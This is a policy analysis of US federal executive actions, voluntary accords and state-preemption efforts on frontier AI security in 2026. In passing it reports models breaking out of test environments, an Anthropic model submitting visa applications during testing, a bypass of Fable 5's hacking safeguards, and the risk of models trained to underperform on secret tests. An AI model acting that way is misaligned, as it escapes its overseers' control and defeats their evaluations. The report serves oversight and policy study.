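The capacity argument is therefore strongest for audits and technical rules and weakest for disclosure. A state needs little expertise to require a company to publish its safety framework, and researchers anywhere can criticize the published document. If Congress created an audit program with licensed auditors and equivalent reporting duties, Illinois could use its law's clause on federal standards to accept compliance with that program in place of its own requirements. The Illinois law would still apply if the federal program later lapsed.

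## Federal executive bodies and voluntary agreements on AI security

No state can match the federal government's technical staff, but those specialists work for many agencies, and Congress has put no agency in charge of AI security. In 2026 the White House used an executive order, export controls and a voluntary accord to try to get the agencies and the leading developers to work together, but none of these measures gave an agency lasting authority over frontier models.

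### What the agencies can test, demand or stop

Six agencies have some of the most important roles.

| Agency | What it can test | What it can demand or stop | Legal basis | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to submit | Nothing | No statute of its own | Specialists within the federal standards institute |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Models' hacking abilities, with classified tests | Security measures on the most sensitive federal networks | Defense and intelligence authorities, plus the June 2026 order | A large technical staff and a classified budget |
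| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office | No regular model testing | Exports of controlled technology without a license | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Staff who mainly handle licenses and export violations |
| CISA | Networks whose owners ask for help | Fixes to civilian federal systems | Homeland security statutes | Still filling hundreds of critical vacancies in September |
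| Energy Department | Models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, if developers agree | Disclosure of secret nuclear weapons data | Atomic Energy Act | 17 national laboratories |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No regular model testing | Documents, testimony, and unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission Act | Lawyers and economists who also cover most other industries |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the United States has to a national testing laboratory for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Bullock notes is not a regulator, so CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A draft House bill would make CAISI a regulator and give it $100 million a year.

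The agencies with stronger legal powers got them for other purposes. The export control office can stop a shipment of chips to a foreign military, but it doesn't specialize in judging how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is. The FTC can sue a company that misled customers about safety, but usually after the product is on sale. The Energy Department's weapons scientists can recognize dangerous nuclear advice, but that knowledge is little help with a model that hacks into banks' computer systems.

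A model that could both write attack code and help design a weapon would concern at least four of the six federal bodies, and no statute names a lead agency. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contained 103 recommendations, gave agencies more to do. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists model evaluations, new standards and grant opportunities among the agencies' responses.

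### Anthropic restricts Mythos

The first big AI security decision of 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and decided not to release it to the public. Bullock calls the model's hacking abilities unprecedented. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI later concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

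No federal licensing law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and states could not demand access for their hospitals or water utilities. If Anthropic had chosen a general release, federal officials would have needed to find a legal power to stop it, as they did two months later with another model.

Bullock credits the Mythos announcement with a sharp change of attitude in Washington. For months the administration had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and had dealt with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws. After April, some senior officials spoke of balancing innovation with safety and considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

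### The June order on testing

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 with technology executives present, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything "to get in the way of that lead" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

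Trump signed a narrower version of the order on June 2, without a ceremony. In May, a senior official told reporters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met with the government about cybersecurity, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right."

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary testing program. It works as follows:

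1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

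The order defines a covered model by what it can do. This avoids the main weakness of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 training operations, which a dangerous model could fall below. But a developer can calculate its own training operations, whereas it needs the NSA to tell it whether its model has passed a classified test. The program also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to make a biological weapon.

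The order does little to settle which agency is in charge of testing. It mentions the Commerce Department only as a body to consult, through the director of the standards institute, and it doesn't mention CAISI. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer could therefore deal with Commerce about a review while the NSA decided whether the model was covered. That could work well if the two agencies shared their results promptly, but the order sets no deadline for this.

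The order treats states as recipients of help. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reports of software flaws and decide which to fix first. Companies and critical infrastructure operators can join voluntarily.

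But the order added no new money. It told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools to detect flaws, rather than to local offices that lack the staff to fix those flaws.

State officials have no part in designing the tests or choosing the trusted partners. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers, but doesn't mention states. California's emergency office could therefore have a developer's confidential summary of its risks while the NSA has a classified assessment of the same model, without either knowing what the other had concluded.

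The order imposes no penalty on developers that refuse to take part, and it rules out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licensing. It also gives developers no enforceable rights, so a company that disagreed with the NSA about its model couldn't use the order to challenge the decision in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the program "voluntary in form" but stressed how many procedures it created, including the classified tests and the review period before release.

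Outsiders could not see how the program worked. On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train models to do badly on them and attackers could learn from them. There is less reason to hide the procedure. Publishing the steps, deadlines and each agency's duties would let smaller developers know what to expect without revealing how to write an attack.

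### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump's order, while the agencies still had weeks to set up the voluntary program, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Anthropic had just publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards meant to limit its use for hacking. A US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around those safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

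On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied everywhere, even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national as an export. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned off both models for every customer.

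Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's other models remained available. Refusing to comply would have been dangerous for the company because willful violations of the export statute can bring fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

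#### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

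Mayer Brown found both uses new and raised several doubts about them. The export statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person.

Remote access may be the hardest point for the government. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control office had concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no underlying technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the office power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the office lacked that power.

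Mayer Brown did acknowledge, however, that public reports of the models' offensive abilities supported the government's finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence. But the rule was poorly matched to that risk because it also stopped a Canadian office worker from using the model.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the action as an apparent "significant new application" of export powers that raised questions for the wider AI industry.

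#### How it ended

The Commerce Department eased its restrictions in two steps. First, on June 26, it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the full restriction.

On June 30, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a license any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The reversal probably made it harder for the customer's lawsuit to produce a ruling on whether the Commerce Department had this power.

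States had no formal role in the restriction and no say in ending it. They couldn't have imposed it themselves, because controlling what foreigners may receive is a federal matter. Any state agency or local hospital that was using the models to look for weaknesses in its own systems lost access along with everyone else. After two weeks, the exemption for trusted partners restored one model to some defenders. With an existing list of essential defenders, the government might have been able to exempt them on the first day.

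The episode gave other companies more reason to agree to voluntary requests. On June 26 another AI developer previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The June order did not require the company to agree, but a competitor had just turned off its most advanced models for every customer.

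### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page set of promises that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

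- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other computer systems
- an internal team that confirms the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three

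These promises go further than the June order by covering biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and by applying during training. They also respond to several recent cases in which models broke out of their test environments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord accepts that Congress or an agency might eventually turn its measures into law, but commits the companies to them in the meantime.

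#### A task force with rival camps

On October 4 Trump named the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to direct the administration's work on AI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would head it. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, is chair, and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair, along with Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official.

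The task force has to reconcile people who disagree about AI oversight. Curi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among several agencies. That could reduce fragmentation if the division were clear and each agency had the legal authority to do its share. Otherwise, it would mainly formalize the present arrangement.

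Its first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behavior by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the trigger was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The leaders warned, without a new law to back them, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

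The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Michael would build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would run a working group on the accord, and the President's science advisers would write a report on AI risks. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

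#### The deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

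A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and much of the January deadline by writing standards it already satisfies. The electricity industry's rules carry the same risk, but FERC can send a weak standard back. No federal agency can do that with AI companies' internal standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the audit terms a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably benefit from stricter terms, but the question is a good one because the companies choose their own auditors, as they will under Illinois law. Illinois at least has rules on auditors' independence and on publishing the results. However, its audits don't start until 2028, so the accord could bring auditors into the companies a year or more earlier.

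The administration says other laws will supply the missing penalties. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. Directors who ignore a written warning may have trouble explaining themselves to investors. This is a real incentive, but securities law protects shareholders from losses and false statements. A company could accurately disclose a danger and keep running the model, leaving a hospital across the country to bear the risk.

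State law could do more to make the accord enforceable, even though no state official signed it. If a company wrote its promises under the accord into the safety framework that California requires, the state could sue the company for breaking them.

### The cryptography warning

A discovery in December tested how well these arrangements spread a warning. On the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

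The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

Some parts of government knew about the discovery before the public did. On December 2 the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use.

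The voluntary approach worked well at the start. Two competitors reported their findings to the government before announcing them, and neither published a method that criminals could copy. Neither the June order nor the accord could have forced them to do this. The government then got an independent check from a trusted ally.

Britain's agency got enough information to confirm the finding, but it is less clear what states and localities received beyond the joint public statement. A state technology office that read only that statement would not know which algorithms were weak, so it could not tell whether to start with its court records or its unemployment system. The NSA's notice was meant for sensitive federal networks. CISA cannot order a county to act, and MS-ISAC had lost most of the members it would once have passed advice to.

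Withholding the details from fifty states and thousands of local governments is defensible, since each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and most local offices couldn't evaluate the mathematics. They need a list of systems to check, a date for replacing them, and help paying for the replacements. Officials could provide all three without revealing how to attack anything.

The clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June isn't well suited to the job of replacing a cryptographic algorithm, because it deals with software flaws that a vendor can patch. Replacing an algorithm means finding every program and device that uses it, including old equipment whose manufacturer may have closed. A town might need years to do this, even if it could install a patch in an evening.

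### What flexibility costs

Kupor makes the best case for avoiding fixed rules. He argued to Curi that the worst mistake would be to build regulation on the assumption that knowledge is static, because rigid legislation could be obsolete almost at once. The events of 2026 give that argument some support. A statute written in 2025 to address chatbots that give bad advice might not have helped with a model that finds weaknesses in encryption. The accord, by contrast, was two pages long and could be signed in a day.

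Voluntary cooperation can also give officials information that a regulator might struggle to obtain. Developers may show them an unfinished model more readily if doing so doesn't start a formal proceeding. This depends on trust, which the Fable 5 episode may have damaged. A company now has to consider that reporting a problem under the voluntary program might lead to a compulsory order.

Bullock criticizes the government because it was apparently surprised in June and had to improvise with powers that Congress never designed for AI. He takes no firm position on whether restricting Fable 5 was wise, but argues that even if it was, relying on questionable authority and giving the affected company no due process is a serious problem that legislation should fix. Anthropic, which lost the most from the directive, nonetheless supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory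 process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A fair process can also be fast. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require written reasons within a few days, a chance for the company to respond and a quick court review. Mayer Brown describes another option, in which the Commerce Department would publish the technical abilities that bring a model under export controls. Developers would then know the limit before they released a model. The limit might need frequent updates, but the agency could make them without waiting for Congress.

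These arrangements are harder to make permanent without a statute. A later president can revoke the June order, as Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on his first day in office in January 2025. The accord could lapse even sooner if one company decided that its competitors had stopped keeping their promises. Each company might then prefer to drop its costly controls, although all of them would be safer if everyone kept theirs. The electric utilities faced the same temptation before the 2003 blackout.

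The utilities' voluntary efforts at least left Congress with a bill it could pass. The accord could also help Congress legislate if the companies publish their internal standards and let outsiders compare the audits. If they keep both secret, Congress will have much less to base a law on after the next emergency.

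## Attempts to override state AI laws without a federal replacement

The White House was trying to stop states from imposing binding rules on AI companies while asking the companies for voluntary promises. Congress had failed twice in 2025 to block state rules, so the administration turned to lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies. These efforts have so far affected anti-discrimination rules more than AI security.

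### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The ban had some exceptions, including for general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but the bill would not have replaced the state rules with federal safety rules.

Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money because they were using a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes most provisions unrelated to federal spending or revenue. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main Senate sponsor, but then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests,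 since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban had clearly lost.

But the opposition included members of both parties. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing the ban. Forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators also objected, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the ban even though his attorney general opposed it.

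Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Party leaders left it out in December, so the final act, which gave local police power over drones, left the states' power over AI in place.

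### What Trump ordered in December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute, so Trump told the agencies to use their existing powers. The table draws on the order's text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Tool | Legal theory | Deadline | Known result |
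|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | State laws burden interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | None of its own, since the list only guides the other tools | March 11 | Still unpublished on April 29 |
| Conditions on broadband money | The federal government may attach terms to grants | March 11 | Exclusions depend on the Commerce list |
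| FCC proceeding on AI reporting and disclosure | A federal agency's rule can preempt state law | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | No deadline had begun to run by April 29 |
| FTC policy statement on truthful AI outputs | State laws that force a model to mislead people conflict with the federal ban on deception | March 11 | Draft released for comment July 1 |

No court had ruled on the task force's or the FTC's theory by late November, and none appears to have ruled on the broadband conditions or an FCC standard for AI.

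The Commerce list determines which states would lose broadband money, and its publication starts the FCC's 90-day period. A delay therefore holds up both Commerce's broadband exclusions and the FCC's proceeding, but the task force doesn't have to wait for the list. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that Commerce had missed its deadline by seven weeks.

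#### The broadband money

The broadband condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. Trump wanted to exclude states with onerous AI laws, as far as federal law allows, from "non-deployment funds," the money left after a state has paid to build its connections.

Trump also told the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten the broadband program. That explanation would help in court, because a grant condition has to relate to the program's purpose. The argument is that AI applications depend on fast networks, so rules that hold back AI also undermine the program. But the connection is weak for a frontier safety law. Requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework doesn't make it harder to lay cable in rural Nebraska. States had also joined the program years before Trump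 announced the condition, and the president, not Congress, added it.

Trump told other agencies to consider similar terms for their own discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law could qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. The statute would remain law, but the attorney general could not enforce it, and the legislature might have no say in the agreement.

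#### The two commissions

The FCC proceeding could affect frontier safety laws most directly, because those laws mainly require companies to disclose and report information. But an agency's rule can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given the agency, and the FCC's statute covers communication by wire and radio. The commission would have to persuade a court that this authority extends to a developer's plan for preventing model theft.

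An FCC standard might also be useful without preempting anything, since SB 53 lets California accept equivalent federal incident reports.

The FTC's theory concerns a different kind of law, such as one requiring a company to adjust a hiring model that rejects more women than men. Under this theory, an adjustment that makes the model's answers less accurate could deceive the people who rely on them, so the federal ban on deceptive practices would override the state law. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to approve the draft for comment. It describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

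EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory has little bearing on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they require developers to describe their precautions and don't dictate a model's answers.

### The Colorado case

*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The attorney general or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

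The department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The state's 2024 law required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It was the only state law Trump singled out in the December order.

xAI had sued on April 9 on four grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The department took up only equal protection. It argued that the law forced companies to discriminate by making them prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. In a statement from the Justice Department (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Civil Rights Division, called it illegal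 to make companies build "woke DEI ideology" into their products.

The December order had led people to expect a different case. Trump had named interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations as grounds for suing, but the department used neither. Cooper and colleagues noted that its complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states and that its announcement didn't mention the task force, but they thought the order might well have prompted the department to intervene.

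On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The agreement let xAI wait to request an injunction until the state had finished its rules or replaced the law. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The legislature then replaced the law, by votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. Polis signed the new version on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, companies no longer have a duty to prevent discriminatory results or to carry out detailed impact assessments, but they must tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and allow for corrections and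 human review.

The lawsuit probably sped up Colorado's move away from the old law, which had already begun. Legislators had postponed the law from February to June 2026, both Polis and Weiser had expressed doubts about it, and the new bill reflected the recommendations of a group that Polis had convened the previous fall. The National Law Review attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from Washington, but the extent of the administration's influence is debatable.

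The administration got much of what it wanted without winning in court, but it also got no precedent. EPIC noted that the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, in which case no court would rule on them. Other states with similar laws would know that the federal government might sue them, but not whether it would win.

### No known challenge to a frontier safety law

The task force does not appear to have challenged California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The Justice Department's two known court filings against state AI laws concerned a Colorado law on discrimination and a Minnesota law on sexual images.

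Timing may explain this for New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, but SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. The department could argue that SB 53 compels speech or burdens interstate commerce. The December order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information.

Politics may be part of the reason. The administration changed its attitude to AI security after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by September it was asking the leading developers for internal controls and outside audits. It would be awkward for the administration to ask a court to free the same companies from having to publish their safety frameworks.

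The Justice Department wants fewer state rules for AI companies, but it is also preparing to prosecute some of those companies under federal law. In November it created another group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). On December 3 it announced how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI (Justice Department, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026).

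### How courts have treated requests to block state laws

A company that wants to stop a state law before a full trial asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair, and how an injunction would affect the state and the public. TikTok met this test in Montana, while xAI has failed it twice.

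In December 2025, xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April 2026. This case is more relevant to the frontier safety laws than the Colorado case is, because those laws also compel disclosure. A ruling that developers can't be made to describe their training data could endanger rules that make them describe their safeguards.

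Nearly unanimous majorities in Minnesota's legislature passed a ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026 and asked for emergency relief two days later, just before the law took effect on August 1. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, which showed that its harm wasn't urgent. On September 4 the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, finding no irreparable harm and a balance of interests "steeply" in the state's favor. The judge didn't address whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, and the company appealed the same day.

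The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, citing Trump's December order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that the state's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one and could cover an artificial picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which points to a possible drafting flaw. It also warned that excessive state measures could harm national security. That warning is hard to believe for a law about fake nude pictures, and making it here could weaken the same argument in a case about models that can attack a power grid.

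The filing is also hard to reconcile with the administration's promises on child safety. Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child protection laws. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimates that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after a new feature appeared in December 2025, including about 23,000 of children.

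Anyone planning to block the New York or Illinois law before January 1 would also have a timing problem. New York's governor signed the final text in March, and Illinois's governor signed in July. A developer that sued in late December would have waited longer than xAI did, though judges in those states don't have to follow the Minnesota ruling.

### Competitiveness, cost and the limits of presidential power

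The administration mainly argues that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that companies can't win under fifty sets of rules. Trump wrote in the December order that differing state laws are hardest on start-ups. A large company can hire a lawyer for each state, while a firm with ten employees may decide not to sell in some of them. He also objected that some state laws make models give false answers to satisfy anti-discrimination rules, and that others regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

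The argument about start-ups is reasonable for laws like Colorado's first AI law, which applied to many businesses that use AI to make decisions. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because their main duties fall only on large developers and the three laws are similar. The point about borders is stronger, because California's rules for a model affect everyone who uses it.

EPIC's president, Alan Butler, objected to the use of an executive order to override state laws, writing four days after Trump signed it that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." EPIC has since made the same objection to each of the administration's steps. Preemption comes from valid federal law, and an order stating a policy of light regulation is not a law that binds the states.

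EPIC is right on this point, though the order is more modest than its critics sometimes suggest. Trump told the attorney general to ask courts to void state laws and told his advisers to write a proposal for Congress, but he didn't declare any state law void himself. The Justice Department may bring a constitutional claim against a state without new legislation. EPIC's objection is stronger against the grant conditions and the two commissions, because there the administration needs powers that Congress may never have given it.

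A threat to withhold broadband money can affect a state even if its legal basis is weak. A legislature that expects to lose the money may drop a bill before finding out whether the funding condition is legal. The federal government gives up little by making the threat, but a state has to risk the money to test it.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the proposal Trump had ordered, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set one minimally burdensome national standard.

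Under the proposal, states would keep several powers. They could enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. They could decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not do three things:

- regulate AI development, which the White House calls inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security
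- unduly burden people's use of AI for something that would be lawful without it
- penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law

The first restriction would probably displace most of the three frontier safety laws, since they regulate how companies train, test and protect their models. The third could prevent a state from penalizing a developer whose weak safeguards helped a criminal attack a hospital. Supporters can reply that nobody holds a carmaker responsible for a bank robber's getaway, but the comparison is weaker when the developer knew of a specific danger and could have reduced it cheaply.

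The White House offered little to replace these state rules. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for their risks, in consultation with developers. It did not ask Congress to require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, and it opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Most of Congress's earlier preemption laws gave a federal agency responsibility for what the states had regulated, but this plan would end the states' role in frontier safety without doing so.

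Governors have not taken a unified position. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* described the proposal without endorsing or opposing it, and noted that it would give the federal government a larger role while preserving some state authority. That caution is unsurprising, since the association is bipartisan and its members include both Newsom, who signed SB 53, and Polis, who supported the ten-year ban.

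### A dispute about method or about ends

Both sides say they want a national law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). This request should have pleased the administration if conflicting state laws were the only problem.

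Five days later, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reported that Blanche opposed new AI laws and pointed to existing regulations. In March, the White House had asked for a federal standard with few new duties. The administration therefore wants less regulation as well as uniform rules, and a strict federal law would conflict with the first goal just as strict state laws would.

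State officials also have goals besides safety. Many want to keep the power to act when the federal government doesn't, and some may like the attention that comes with regulating famous companies. These goals may lead them to oppose even a strong federal law that bars states from adding their own rules.

The disagreement is deeper on some subjects than on others. On discrimination, the two sides disagree about what the law should achieve. Colorado's first law treated unequal results as a harm that companies should prevent, while the Justice Department considered that duty itself a form of discrimination. Moving the rule into federal law would not satisfy either side.

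The administration and the states are closer on AI security. Both want developers to watch for dangerous abilities, bring in outside auditors and report serious failures, and the September accord and the Illinois law include some of the same measures. The main difference is that a state can sue a company for breaking its rules, while the administration has preferred to rely on companies' promises. They mostly disagree about method, but they could come to disagree about goals if a safeguard required a company to delay a valuable model. The administration would then have to decide how much of the US lead over China to risk, and a state might decide differently.

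The administration's tools do little to settle either kind of disagreement. A lawsuit can overturn a state law, and a grant condition can penalize a state for passing one, but neither commits the state and federal governments to an outcome that both can check. The two governments could start by agreeing on something narrow, such as how quickly a developer must report the theft of a model to both of them.

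## How one AI security incident would be reported

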